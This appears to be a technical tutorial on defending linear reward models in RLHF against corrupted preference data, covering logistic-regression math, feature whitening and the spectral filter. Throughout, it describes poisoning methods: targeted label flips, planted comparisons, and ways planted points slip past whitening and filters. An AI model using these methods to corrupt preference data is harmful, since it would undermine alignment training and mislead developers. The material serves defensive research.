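# Robust high-dimensional statistics for reward models that are linear in learned features

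## Linear reward models and corrupted comparisons

A reward model gives each response a number, higher for responses that people like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The data come in pairs because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one on a scale.

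Some of the comparisons may be false because an annotator is careless or works for someone who wants the model to favour a product or an opinion. Robust statistics is the study of estimation when a small share of the data may be arbitrary. Until 2016, its accurate methods took time exponential in the number of dimensions, and its fast ones lost accuracy as the dimension grew. That year, two groups of computer scientists introduced polynomial-time methods whose error hardly grows with the dimension. The best known, the spectral filter, repeatedly finds the direction in which the data vary most and removes the points furthest out along it. Such methods are a natural fit for a reward model that is linear in fixed features, because fitting it amounts to logistic regression in a few thousand dimensions.

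### From preferences to logistic regression

A linear reward model represents a prompt and response as a fixed vector φ of d features and scores the response as θ·φ. Training changes only the weight vector θ.

To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), an annotator prefers A with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) turns this into σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). With a linear reward, r(A) − r(B) equals θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Call φ(A) − φ(B) the difference vector x, and let the label o be +1 if the annotator preferred A and −1 if B. Then

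P(o = +1) = σ(θ·x).

The number θ·x is the logit of the probability that A wins. A logit of 0 means that A and B are equally likely to win, and a logit of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. Any part of the features that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction. Swapping A and B reverses the signs of x and o and changes nothing else, so the regression needs no intercept.

Fitting θ means minimising the average logistic loss over the n comparisons,

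ℓᵢ(θ) = log(1 + exp(−oᵢ θ·xᵢ)),

often with a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps θ from growing without limit. The gradient of one term is

∇ℓᵢ(θ) = −oᵢ σ(−oᵢ θ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

This gradient lies along xᵢ, and its length is ‖xᵢ‖ times the probability that the current model gives to the opposite of the label. The gradient is therefore close to zero when the model confidently predicts the label, and its length is close to ‖xᵢ‖ when the model confidently predicts the opposite. The second derivative is σ(θ·xᵢ)(1 − σ(θ·xᵢ)) xᵢxᵢᵀ. Its average over the comparisons is the curvature of the loss, which determines how far a wrong gradient moves θ.

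Flipping a label from oᵢ to −oᵢ changes the gradient by oᵢxᵢ, whatever the value of θ. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, when the model's log-probabilities are linear in features. They note that a similar identity holds for linear reward models. If the features could change during training, the shift would depend on the current parameters and the loss would no longer be convex. With fixed features, an attacker can add up the effects of flips in advance. A defender can do the same up to sign because, as Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the size of a flip's effect depends only on the length of x, which the flip doesn't change.

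The same identity shows how the bound depends on dimension. Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1, as the theory commonly assumes. Each x then has length at most 2, so flipping an ε-fraction of the labels changes the average gradient by at most 2ε. The fitted θ moves by at most 2ε/m, where m is the smallest curvature in any direction. The variances of x over all d directions sum to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 4/d. Since the logistic factor σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4, m is at most 1/d without a penalty, and the bound on the movement of θ is at least 2εd. With d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, that is about 82, while a θ that produces logits of typical size 1 on such features has length around 32, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. A real attack may move θ much less than the bound allows, and adding a penalty lowers the bound but introduces some bias.

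### Where the features come from

The simplest source of features is a frozen embedding, a vector that a pretrained model computes once for each prompt and response. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used embeddings of Amazon reviews from BERT, an older Google language model. A linear reward on these embeddings reached 91.5% test accuracy, against 92.3% for a three-layer network. On a public set of conversations with an assistant, *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% for a linear reward and 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, though GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a weak baseline. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports strong results from a linear head on frozen features of models that handle images and text. It also warns that higher accuracy on preference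 pairs need not make a reward model better at picking the best of several samples.

Another source is an already trained reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design as a small linear layer on top of a language model, applied to the hidden state (the model's internal vector) at the last token. If everything below that layer is frozen, the reward is linear in the hidden state, and d is the model's hidden size. Among openly released models, d is 2,048 for Llama 3.2 1B, 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5,120 for Qwen3-32B and 7,168 for DeepSeek-V3. If the lower layers were also trained on the corrupted comparisons, part of the damage may already be in φ, and refitting θ will not remove it.

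Sparse autoencoders give much larger d. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each active feature. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts a linear reward on 16 times as many features as the hidden size of the Llama 3 model used, or 65,536 for the 8B model. Training freezes the autoencoder but continues to update the language-model layers beneath it, so the features are not strictly fixed. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extracts 16,384 features from reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons. With that many comparisons, there are about 50 per feature at d = 2,048 but fewer than two at d = 65,536, where a linear model without a penalty may fit every label perfectly, including false ones.

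### What the attacker may change

Under label corruption, the attacker changes only the labels of an ε-fraction of the comparisons. Wu and colleagues assume this attacker, reasoning that developers usually choose the responses before any annotator sees them. Their examples include fake accounts on a crowdsourcing site, bribed annotators, and malware on an annotator's machine. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes another example, an untrustworthy training service that reverses the labels on one chosen topic. In all these cases the difference vectors are unchanged, so a defender can compute their covariance without correcting for the attack.

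Under sample corruption, the attacker replaces an ε-fraction of the comparisons entirely, both responses and labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker inspect the whole dataset and then alter up to εn comparisons in any way. The paper calls this Huber contamination. Statisticians usually keep that name for a weaker setting, in which each data point comes from some arbitrary other distribution with probability ε, and the attacker cannot inspect the honest points and choose which to remove.

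The weaker setting is close to one where the attacker only adds data, for example by publishing a poisoned dataset that a developer merges with a clean one. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses such an attacker and assumes that, for any vector z, the attacker can write a pair of responses whose features differ by z. This is generous for text embeddings, since the attacker has to find actual sentences with that difference. An attacker who replaces comparisons can also delete genuine ones. They can read the data, find the genuine comparisons that determine θ in the direction they care about, and overwrite those. Even if the developer then removed every planted comparison, the remaining sample would be skewed because the overwritten ones would still be missing.

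### Measuring the damage

Let θ* be the true weight vector and θ̂ the fitted one. The simplest error measure is the distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖, which treats all directions equally, including those in which responses rarely differ.

The covariance-weighted distance corrects for this. It is the square root of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*), where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over genuine comparisons (the covariance of x if the order of the two responses is random). Multiplying out shows that this equals the root-mean-square value of (θ̂ − θ*)·x, which is the typical error in a comparison's logit. The two distances can differ greatly when coverage is poor, meaning that x has very little variance in some direction, because θ̂ can then be far off in that direction while the typical logit barely changes.

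People who use the reward to choose between responses often care most about the fraction of comparisons it ranks wrongly, meaning those where θ̂·x and θ*·x have opposite signs. Doubling θ̂ changes both distances but not this fraction. A ranking can be wrong only if the error in the logit is at least as large as the true logit, so when the covariance-weighted distance is small, wrong rankings occur mostly in near-ties.

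The covariance-weighted distance and the share of wrong rankings are both averages over ordinary comparisons, so they can miss a targeted attack. An attacker who wants one particular response to score highly needs θ̂ to be wrong only along that response's features. In thousands of dimensions, that direction can have so little variance in ordinary data that the error barely changes either average. The plain distance counts the error in full, but it counts an equally large error in a direction that no response uses just as much.

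### One invented comparison

Suppose d = 2, with the first feature measuring how correct a response is and the second how courteous. In five comparisons, the responses differ by one unit of correctness, x = (1, 0), and annotators prefer the more correct one four times. In another five, the responses differ by one unit of courtesy, x = (0, 1), and annotators prefer the more courteous one four times. No comparison mixes the features, so each weight can be fitted separately. Each must satisfy σ(θⱼ) = 4/5, which gives θ ≈ (1.39, 1.39).

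Now add one invented comparison: a response that is ten units more courteous than its rival, x = (0, 10), and loses. The first weight does not change. The second must satisfy

5σ(θ₂) − 4 + 10σ(10θ₂) = 0,

where the first two terms come from the five genuine comparisons and the last from the invented one. At θ₂ = 0 the genuine terms sum to −1.5 and the invented term is +5. The total is positive, so the loss still falls as θ₂ goes below zero. The solution is θ₂ = −0.16, and the reward model now penalises courtesy.

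| Change to the ten comparisons | Fitted θ | Distance in θ | Typical logit error | Rankings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.39, 1.39) | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Flip one courtesy label | (1.39, 0.41) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Add the invented comparison | (1.39, −0.16) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 5 of 10 |
| Put it in place of a genuine win for courtesy | (1.39, −0.20) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5 of 10 |

The table reports errors on the ten original comparisons, using the clean fit in place of θ*. An attacker who can only flip comparisons would need to flip two of the ten to reverse the sign of θ₂.

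A longer planted vector has more effect, but only up to a limit. With x = (0, 2), the longest difference possible when feature vectors have length at most 1, θ₂ falls only to 0.22 and keeps its sign. With x = (0, 1000), it ends at −0.0065. The gradient of the planted comparison vanishes once the fit predicts its label with confidence, and with such a long vector a tiny negative weight is enough for that. A single extreme comparison can therefore erase what the data show about one direction, but it cannot drive θ to infinity as a single outlier can in least-squares regression. To push a weight far in the wrong direction, the attacker needs several planted comparisons of moderate length, which are also harder to spot.

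### Evidence from poisoning experiments

Experiments on language models show that a small share of false comparisons can do real damage if the attacker chooses them well. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by length. From a public set of safety comparisons, they took pairs in which the shorter response had won and a clean reward model scored the two responses about equally. They flipped the pairs with the largest gap in length, 5% of the data. After RLHF, a model built on Meta's LLaMA-7B gave longer answers than its clean counterpart on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the flips were chosen at random from the pairs where the shorter response had won. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones fell from 69.9% to 69.0%.

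Wu and colleagues needed much less corruption. They chose as their target the response that a clean reward model scored lowest, then flipped the comparisons whose losing response most resembled it. On a set of 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping 0.3%, or about 90 labels, was enough for the LLaMA-7B reward model to rank the target above every response they compared it with. They ran this only once because of the cost, and they caution against generalising the number because the dataset reuses a limited stock of prompts and responses, so the target has many near-copies whose labels all serve the attack. Other tasks required more flips. On two of three simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded only a little over half the time. On the Amazon reviews, complete success took 10% flips against the linear reward and 5% against the three-layer network, which is encouraging for linear models,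 but it is one dataset.

Shi and colleagues used features from a sparse autoencoder to find the comparisons that taught safety most strongly. Flipping the labels on 0.5% of the data, around 500 of these comparisons, cut the safety score of a 1-billion-parameter reward model from 92.3 to 83.1 and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 94.9 to 86.9. Scores on ordinary chat stayed about the same. Flipping the same number of labels at random had almost no effect.

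Random errors are surprisingly harmless. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels at random and had to flip 16% of them for one reward model and 33% for another to halve the average margin between winning and losing responses. The choice of pairs mattered here too. At 30% corruption, flipping the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the clearest cases left it mostly intact. This pattern may not carry over to linear rewards, where a flip shifts the gradient by x. The clearest cases have the largest component of x along θ, so one would expect flips on them to hurt more. Wu's models were fine-tuned networks, which may account for the difference.

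An attacker can also corrupt a reward model by adding comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) mixed invented pairs into two public datasets, at rates of 1% to 5%, to make a language model mention a chosen company or group in a chosen tone. In 80% to 95% of cases, the poisoned reward models ranked the planted kind of reply above the one people had originally preferred. On one dataset, the clean model already favoured the planted replies 65% of the time, presumably because a capable language model had written them. Accuracy on genuine test pairs was 72.6% before poisoning and 72.7% after, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the attack.

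Later work covers more settings. *POISONBENCH*, by Fu, Sharma and colleagues, tested 22 widely used models in eight scenarios. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference data of a model that handles images, and the effect persisted through five passes of training. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found weaker results. With 10% of pairs poisoned, two language models learned to prefer the planted response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the text they wrote for new prompts, so corrupting the reward or the training pairs does not necessarily corrupt a model's behaviour.

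Recent theoretical work studies how many labels an attacker must flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how to reduce the number of flips in a poisoned dataset while still producing the same reward function. The attack paper by Yang and colleagues gives a lower bound on the number of flips. With features of length at most 1, it must be at least proportional to the length of the clean loss's gradient at the attacker's target. That gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so for a fixed target the required number of flips grows with n. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds a similar pattern empirically in public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, where the number of manipulated votes needed to lift a model grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

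This is why corruption should be measured by the fraction ε, and why collecting more data does not help by itself if the attacker's share stays the same. That share depends on how many people did the labelling. Wu and colleagues point out that about 330,000 question-answer pairs in the safety data they used came from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. That is a larger share than Wang and colleagues or Shi and colleagues needed.

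## Examining and whitening the features

Robust methods separate false data from genuine data by making assumptions about what genuine data look like. The spectral filter treats unusually large variance in some direction as a sign of corruption, so a developer has to know how much variance is usual. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, describe a common version of the filter that assumes a variance of 1 in every direction. If the developer expects 1% corruption, this version starts removing points once any direction has a variance above about 1.14. Language-model features are far from meeting this assumption. On raw features, the filter would mostly remove genuine comparisons that lie along the direction of largest variance. The developer should therefore check the difference vectors and rescale them before filtering.

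### Checking the difference vectors

The spectrum of the covariance Σ is its eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, which give the variance along d perpendicular directions. Σ does not depend on the labels, because it averages xxᵀ, and x and −x give the same product. But standard software for principal component analysis, which finds these directions, subtracts the average row first. If every row is winner minus loser, that average depends on the labels. Skipping the subtraction or randomising the order within each pair avoids the problem.

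The effective rank, a useful summary of the spectrum, is the trace of Σ (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by the largest eigenvalue. It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction and is close to 1 if a single direction holds nearly all of it. *Improved covariance estimation* (2022) reviews error bounds for covariance estimates that depend on the effective rank and not on d.

Other authors use "effective rank" for different quantities, and the difference can be large. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured the hidden states of individual tokens in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with d = 1,024. The third column below follows from the second.

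| Layer and scaling | Variance in top direction | Trace / top eigenvalue | Entropy-based rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, raw | 99.5% | 1.0 | 1.06 | 120 |
| Middle, each vector scaled to equal length | 5.8% | 17 | 309 | 718 |
| Last, raw | 13.4% | 7.5 | 193 | 771 |
| Last, each vector scaled to equal length | 13.1% | 7.6 | 192 | 765 |

The entropy-based rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their sum. RankMe applies the same formula to singular values, which grow like the square roots of the eigenvalues, so a dominant direction affects it much less. The threshold of an unscaled filter has to be set by the top eigenvalue, so the relevant number here is the trace divided by the top eigenvalue, which can be low even when RankMe is high.

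The spread of vector lengths is a separate check. Whitened Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length, about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in any high dimension. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, tested six image and image–text encoders and found a spread 5.9 to 7.6 times as wide as that of Gaussian data with the same covariance. They attribute this to a scale factor that varies between inputs and multiplies all the low-variance directions together. A length cut-off set to catch 1% of Gaussian data would catch 31% of their genuine images. Setting the cut-off from the observed lengths brought the figure back to 1%. Their data were single embeddings, and subtracting the features of two responses to the same prompt may cancel some of the shared scale, so a developer needs to measure the spread again on x.

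The covariance for this check should come from one half of the data and the lengths from the other. Whitening a sample with its own covariance forces the average squared length to be exactly d whatever the data, which makes the match with Gaussian theory look better than it is. Ahnouch and Elaachak also ran every test on artificial Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, a control that a developer can copy with little effort.

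*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives a procedure for measuring how heavy the tails are. About 5,000 vectors are projected onto the top k = 128 directions and whitened. The measure is the average fourth power of the whitened vectors' lengths, divided by k², minus (1 + 2/k). It is zero for Gaussian data and larger for heavier tails. Testing random directions would reveal little, because projecting onto a random direction adds up many coordinates, and such sums tend to look Gaussian even when the data are not.

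### What researchers have found in embeddings

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every model examined so far, a few coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. These massive values occur at a single token position and barely change between inputs. Their size varies by model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in similar models one or two directions explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. Values in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40, and in models of that type it takes hundreds of directions to explain as much variance. Massive values shrink towards the final layers. The last layer has its own outlier coordinates, which are extreme for most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links them to a tendency to predict common words.

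Much of this disappears from a reward model's data, because a value that is the same for both responses cancels in x. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates the extreme values at start tokens and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. But if φ comes from the last token at a middle layer, and only one response ends with a full stop, x could have one enormous coordinate that reflects only punctuation. Scaling each φ to length 1 before subtracting should prevent this. It also guarantees the bounded features that the theory assumes and limits the length of a planted difference vector, though it discards any information in φ's length. Wang found that this scaling changed almost nothing at the last layer, because the model already normalises there.

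Apart from the outliers, the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, with the k-th proportional to 1/k^α. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in last-token states of open models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. With d = 4,096, the effective rank is about 22 for α = 0.8, 9 for α = 1 and 5 for α = 1.2. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on instructions and then on preferences spread the variance over more directions, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers concentrated it. A covariance measured on the base model may therefore be wrong for a fine-tuned version.

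The data also have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that near any one point they vary in far fewer directions than there are coordinates. *Less is More* (2025) estimated this from distances between neighbouring token embeddings and found wide variation between tokens. Σ can still have high rank, because a curved surface can extend along hundreds of straight directions. But low intrinsic dimension does suggest that embeddings form many regions of different shapes, which a single covariance describes only roughly.

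Evidence on the tails is mixed. *DartQuant* (2025) found that language model activations were close to a Laplace distribution, whose tails are too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. *ICA Lens* (2026) found near-Gaussian projections on random directions in three models but heavier tails along the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. On the 128-direction test, language models' input embedding tables had an excess of only 0.07 to 0.13, against 0.28 to 0.49 for image features. Because the tails depend on the direction, a developer should check the leading directions of x and any that an attacker seems likely to target.

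### Whitening and its circularity

Whitening replaces x with Σ^(−1/2)x. In practice, this means rotating x onto the eigenvectors of Σ and dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. Replacing θ with Σ^(1/2)θ at the same time leaves every logit unchanged. The Euclidean distance between two whitened weight vectors equals the covariance-weighted distance between the originals, so a bound on it also bounds the typical logit error. After whitening, however, a penalty on the weights penalises large logits instead of large original weights.

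The drawback of whitening is that it magnifies the directions with the least variance. If α = 1 and d = 4,096, it stretches the last direction 64 times as much as the first. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's encoders, the leading directions held 66–69% of the squared length before whitening and 9–27% after it. Some directions may have no variance, for instance when there are fewer comparisons than features. *GlowQ* (2026) describes two standard remedies: ignoring those directions or adding a small constant to every eigenvalue. The constant also limits the stretching.

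Whether whitening the features improves prediction depends on the model that produced them. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) tested a classifier with regularised whitening on embeddings from two models. With E5-Mistral, which is built on a text generator, the classifier beat a linear probe in all 16 settings, by 3.1 points on average. With BGE-large, an encoder that reads text in both directions, it did worse than choosing the nearest class average in all 16 settings. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that whitening weakened the match between embedding directions and people's ratings of words. A developer can avoid the question of whether whitening helps prediction by using the whitened vectors only to decide which comparisons to drop, then fitting the reward on the original features.

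Estimating Σ is the harder problem. If the developer estimates it from the data to be filtered, the whitened data have variance exactly 1 in every direction, so a filter that looks for larger variance removes nothing. Suppose genuine comparisons have variance 1 along some direction, and an attacker replaces 1% of all comparisons with vectors of length 10 along it. The variance there rises to 1.99. Whitening divides the data along that direction by 1.41, which returns the variance to 1, and the filter misses the planted vectors. An attacker can also replace the genuine comparisons that vary along a low-variance direction, which makes whitening stretch that direction even more. If only the labels are corrupted, the ordinary estimate of Σ remains safe to use.

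### Ways to get a trustworthy covariance

**Robust covariance estimation.** The covariance is the mean of the matrices xxᵀ, so methods for robust mean estimation apply to it. At d = 4,096, each matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains the procedure for Gaussian data. It whitens the data with a rough covariance estimate, then takes a robust mean of the matrices, which gives an error of order √ε. It then whitens again with the better estimate and repeats until the error is of order ε log(1/ε). This works because the covariance of a Gaussian determines how much the entries of xxᵀ should vary, which is not true for embeddings whose overall scale changes from input to input.

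*SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) gives an algorithm for general sub-Gaussian data, but calls the problem "much less understood" in that setting. Minsker and Wang (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices*, assume only finite fourth moments and adapt to a covariance of approximately low rank, which is closer to what embeddings look like. The main obstacle is that the general methods need a number of comparisons that grows roughly with d². However, the covariance estimate need not be very accurate. In *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024), whitening with a covariance whose relative error is α gives a robust mean with error of order √(εα). With 1% corruption (ε = 0.01) and up to constants, that is 0.03 standard deviations for α = 0.1 and 0.1 for α = 1.

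**Rescaling by the trace.** The developer can divide every x by a single number, such as the square root of the median squared length, which an attacker with a small share of the data can hardly move. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that the filter works even when the scale is unknown. The drawback is that the filter then compares the variance in every direction with the largest genuine variance. When Wang's last-layer spectrum is scaled to a total variance of 1, the top direction has a variance of 0.134, and an average direction has a standard deviation of 0.031. An attacker with 1% of the data can plant vectors of length 3.7 along an average direction without pushing its variance much above 0.134. These vectors shift the mean in that direction by 0.037, more than a standard deviation of the genuine data. If the developer caps lengths at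 1, the shift falls to 0.01, still a third of a standard deviation.

Rescaling each coordinate separately works well for outlier coordinates, because they stay in fixed positions and the median of |xⱼ| gives a robust scale for each. It cannot fix a direction that mixes many coordinates. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) rescaled the text embeddings in a search system this way, and the share of searches with the right item in the top ten rose from 0.475 to 0.590. With a different prompt format, the share rose only from 0.593 to 0.626.

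Projecting the features onto their top k principal components makes the problem smaller and avoids dividing by tiny eigenvalues, but it deletes any part of the reward that lies in other directions. The most direct evidence on what survives comes from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used each principal component of winner-minus-loser embeddings from 550,000 comparisons as a linear reward. The first component alone scored 73.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 73.3% for a trained linear reward on the same features. Some traits, such as reasoning in one model and creative language in another, were best captured by components beyond the thirtieth, and combining more than about 100 of the 2,048 components brought no further gain. These features came from models already trained as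 reward models, and that training may have enlarged the directions that matter to the reward.

Other work shows that low-variance directions can hold a lot of useful information. When Li and colleagues kept only the top 50 directions of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to 31%, while removing those 50 left it at 97%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction separating true from false statements held 1% or less of the variance on three tasks, compared with 28–36% for the largest direction perpendicular to it. On two other tasks it held 14–17%. Signals of how recently a model saw some data in training, studied in *Fresh in memory* (2025), also lie in low-variance directions. By contrast, the probe in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) performed almost as well with only 64 components, but it was the difference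 between two class averages, which depends mostly on high-variance directions.

A reward that depends on truthfulness could lose a lot if k is in the tens, so a few hundred seems safer. Choosing the directions using labels works better than choosing them by variance. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that a subspace chosen with labels beat the full space, while one chosen by variance did slightly worse. But labels are the easiest thing for an attacker to corrupt. Under sample corruption, an attacker can also add enough variance along a direction of their choice to bring it into the top k.

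**Trusted unlabelled pairs.** Estimating the covariance takes computing time but no labels. The developer samples two responses to each of many trusted prompts, runs them through the frozen model, and averages xxᵀ. Li and colleagues needed about 10,000 samples to summarise the spectrum, and whitening in thousands of dimensions requires many times d samples. The developer can also use these pairs to set clean cut-offs for lengths and tails.

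The risk is that the trusted pairs differ from the real comparisons. Ahnouch and Elaachak cite a test in which whitening one set of images with the covariance of another raised an average measure of non-normality from 0.49 to 0.64. If the trusted pairs contain no computer code, genuine comparisons about code will show far more variance than expected, and the filter will tend to remove them. The pairs should use the same mix of prompts and the same response-writing models as the comparisons. A developer who generated the responses in-house can do this easily, so trusted pairs are probably the best of these options for them. With a public dataset of unclear origin, a developer can only guess which prompts and models to match.

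### Sparse autoencoder features

Features from a sparse autoencoder are never negative and are mostly zero. Shi and colleagues kept 64 of 16,384 active for each token, then summed them over tokens. Because no feature is negative, a longer response gets larger sums in nearly every active feature, and the largest direction in x may mostly reflect the difference in length. Dividing by the number of tokens, as they did when scoring comparisons, removes most of this effect of length.

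Rare features cause a more serious problem. Suppose a feature differs between the two responses in one comparison in 1,000, always by 1. Its variance is 0.001, and whitening turns each of those differences into a value of about 32. In a sub-Gaussian dataset of 100,000 comparisons, values beyond about 5 would be very rare, so a filter that examined this direction would remove exactly the comparisons that carry information about the feature. There are only about 100 of these, so an attacker who controls 1% of the data, or 1,000 comparisons, could overwrite them all. In either case, no estimator can recover the feature's weight from the remaining data.

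Whitening also mixes the features, so the result is neither sparse nor interpretable. For the 65,536 features that Zhang and colleagues used with an 8-billion-parameter model, the whitening matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. Rescaling each feature separately keeps the zeros, but the median of |xⱼ| is zero for a rare feature, so the scale has to come from trusted pairs.

Robust methods for sparse problems, developed since 2017, assume that the unknown mean or weight vector has only k non-zero entries. They search for excess variance only along directions that involve few coordinates, because corruption must appear there to disturb a sparse estimate. The best-known polynomial-time methods need roughly k² log d / ε² samples, compared with d/ε² for dense methods. Ignoring constants, this helps at d = 65,536 only if k is below about 77. Shi and colleagues identified 32 features related to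 safety, so a reward for one narrow trait might be sparse enough, though a general reward might not be. The theory requires a sparse mean or weight vector, so sparse data alone is not enough. Its basic versions also assume Gaussian data with known covariance, an assumption these features are far from meeting.

Sparse features may be more useful for detecting corruption. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) altered comparisons by paraphrasing, adding stock phrases or inserting a hidden trigger, so that a reward model reversed its preference. The altered pairs were clearly distinct from ordinary ones in sparse features but almost indistinguishable in the raw hidden states. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples of such alterations, which a defender facing an unknown attack would lack. *SparseRM* (2025) found that a reward model fed the sparse activations directly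 predicted poorly. A developer could therefore look for suspicious comparisons in the sparse features and still fit the reward on the raw hidden states.

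## Removing outliers with the spectral filter

Whitening prepares the data for robust mean estimation, the basic problem of the field. An attacker has replaced a fraction ε of n points in d dimensions, and a developer wants the mean of the genuine distribution. Fitting a reward leads to this problem because the average gradient of the logistic loss determines θ, and because the average of the difference vectors, each multiplied by its label, points roughly towards θ.

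The examples below use d = 4,096, n = 100,000 and ε = 1%, with genuine points drawn from a Gaussian that has variance 1 in every direction. Without an attack, the average of these points misses the true mean by about √(d/n) = 0.20. This sampling error is spread over all 4,096 directions, so it is only about 0.003 along any one of them. An attacker can concentrate the error they cause in one chosen direction, so even a shift of 0.05 can matter.

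### Why deleting distant points fails

Deleting the points furthest from the mean works in one dimension, where nearly all genuine points lie within three or four standard deviations of it. But in 4,096 dimensions, almost all whitened Gaussian points lie at a distance of 60 to 68 from the mean, close to √d = 64, so a cut-off that spares the genuine points has to be at about 68.

An attacker can stay under the cut-off by putting 1,000 planted points at a single spot 64 away from the mean. No planted point is unusually far out, but together they shift the average by 0.01 × 64 = 0.64, or three times the sampling error. In general the shift is ε√d, which grows with the dimension even when ε is fixed.

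Medians resist outliers in one dimension, but their usual extensions to many dimensions do no better than the plain average here. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each feature separately. Suppose the planted points are one unit above the mean in each of the 4,096 coordinates, which puts them at distance 64 from it. In each coordinate, the extra 1% of values on the upper side moves the median up by about 0.0127. Together these errors come to 0.0127 × 64 = 0.81, which is larger than the error of the plain average.

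The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Each data point pulls on it with the same force, however far away it is, so no single outlier can drag it far. The planted points all pull in the same direction, with total force ε. The genuine points surround the median in all directions, and their pulls nearly cancel. If the median moves a distance s from the true mean, each genuine point pulls it back with an average force of s/√d, because s is tiny compared with the distance of 64 units to each point. The forces balance at s ≈ ε√d, which is 0.64, as before.

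In 1975 the statistician John Tukey proposed a median that considers every direction, and for Gaussian data its error is of order ε in any dimension. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* describes an alternative using a grid of directions that grows exponentially with d. The 2016 methods avoid this search by finding the one direction they need to check.

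### How a shift shows up in the variance

A developer doesn't have to find every planted point. If an attacker scatters planted points in random directions at distance 64, nobody can tell them from genuine ones, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel. Planted points can move the mean far only if they push it in the same direction, which also raises the variance in that direction.

If the planted cluster lies at distance Δ from the true mean in direction v, the average moves by εΔ along v. The variance along v becomes (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)Δ², where the first term comes from the genuine points and the second from the gap between the two groups. The shift is therefore proportional to Δ, and the extra variance is proportional to Δ².

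| Distance Δ of the planted 1% | Shift of the average | Variance along v |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.64 | 41.5 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.15 |

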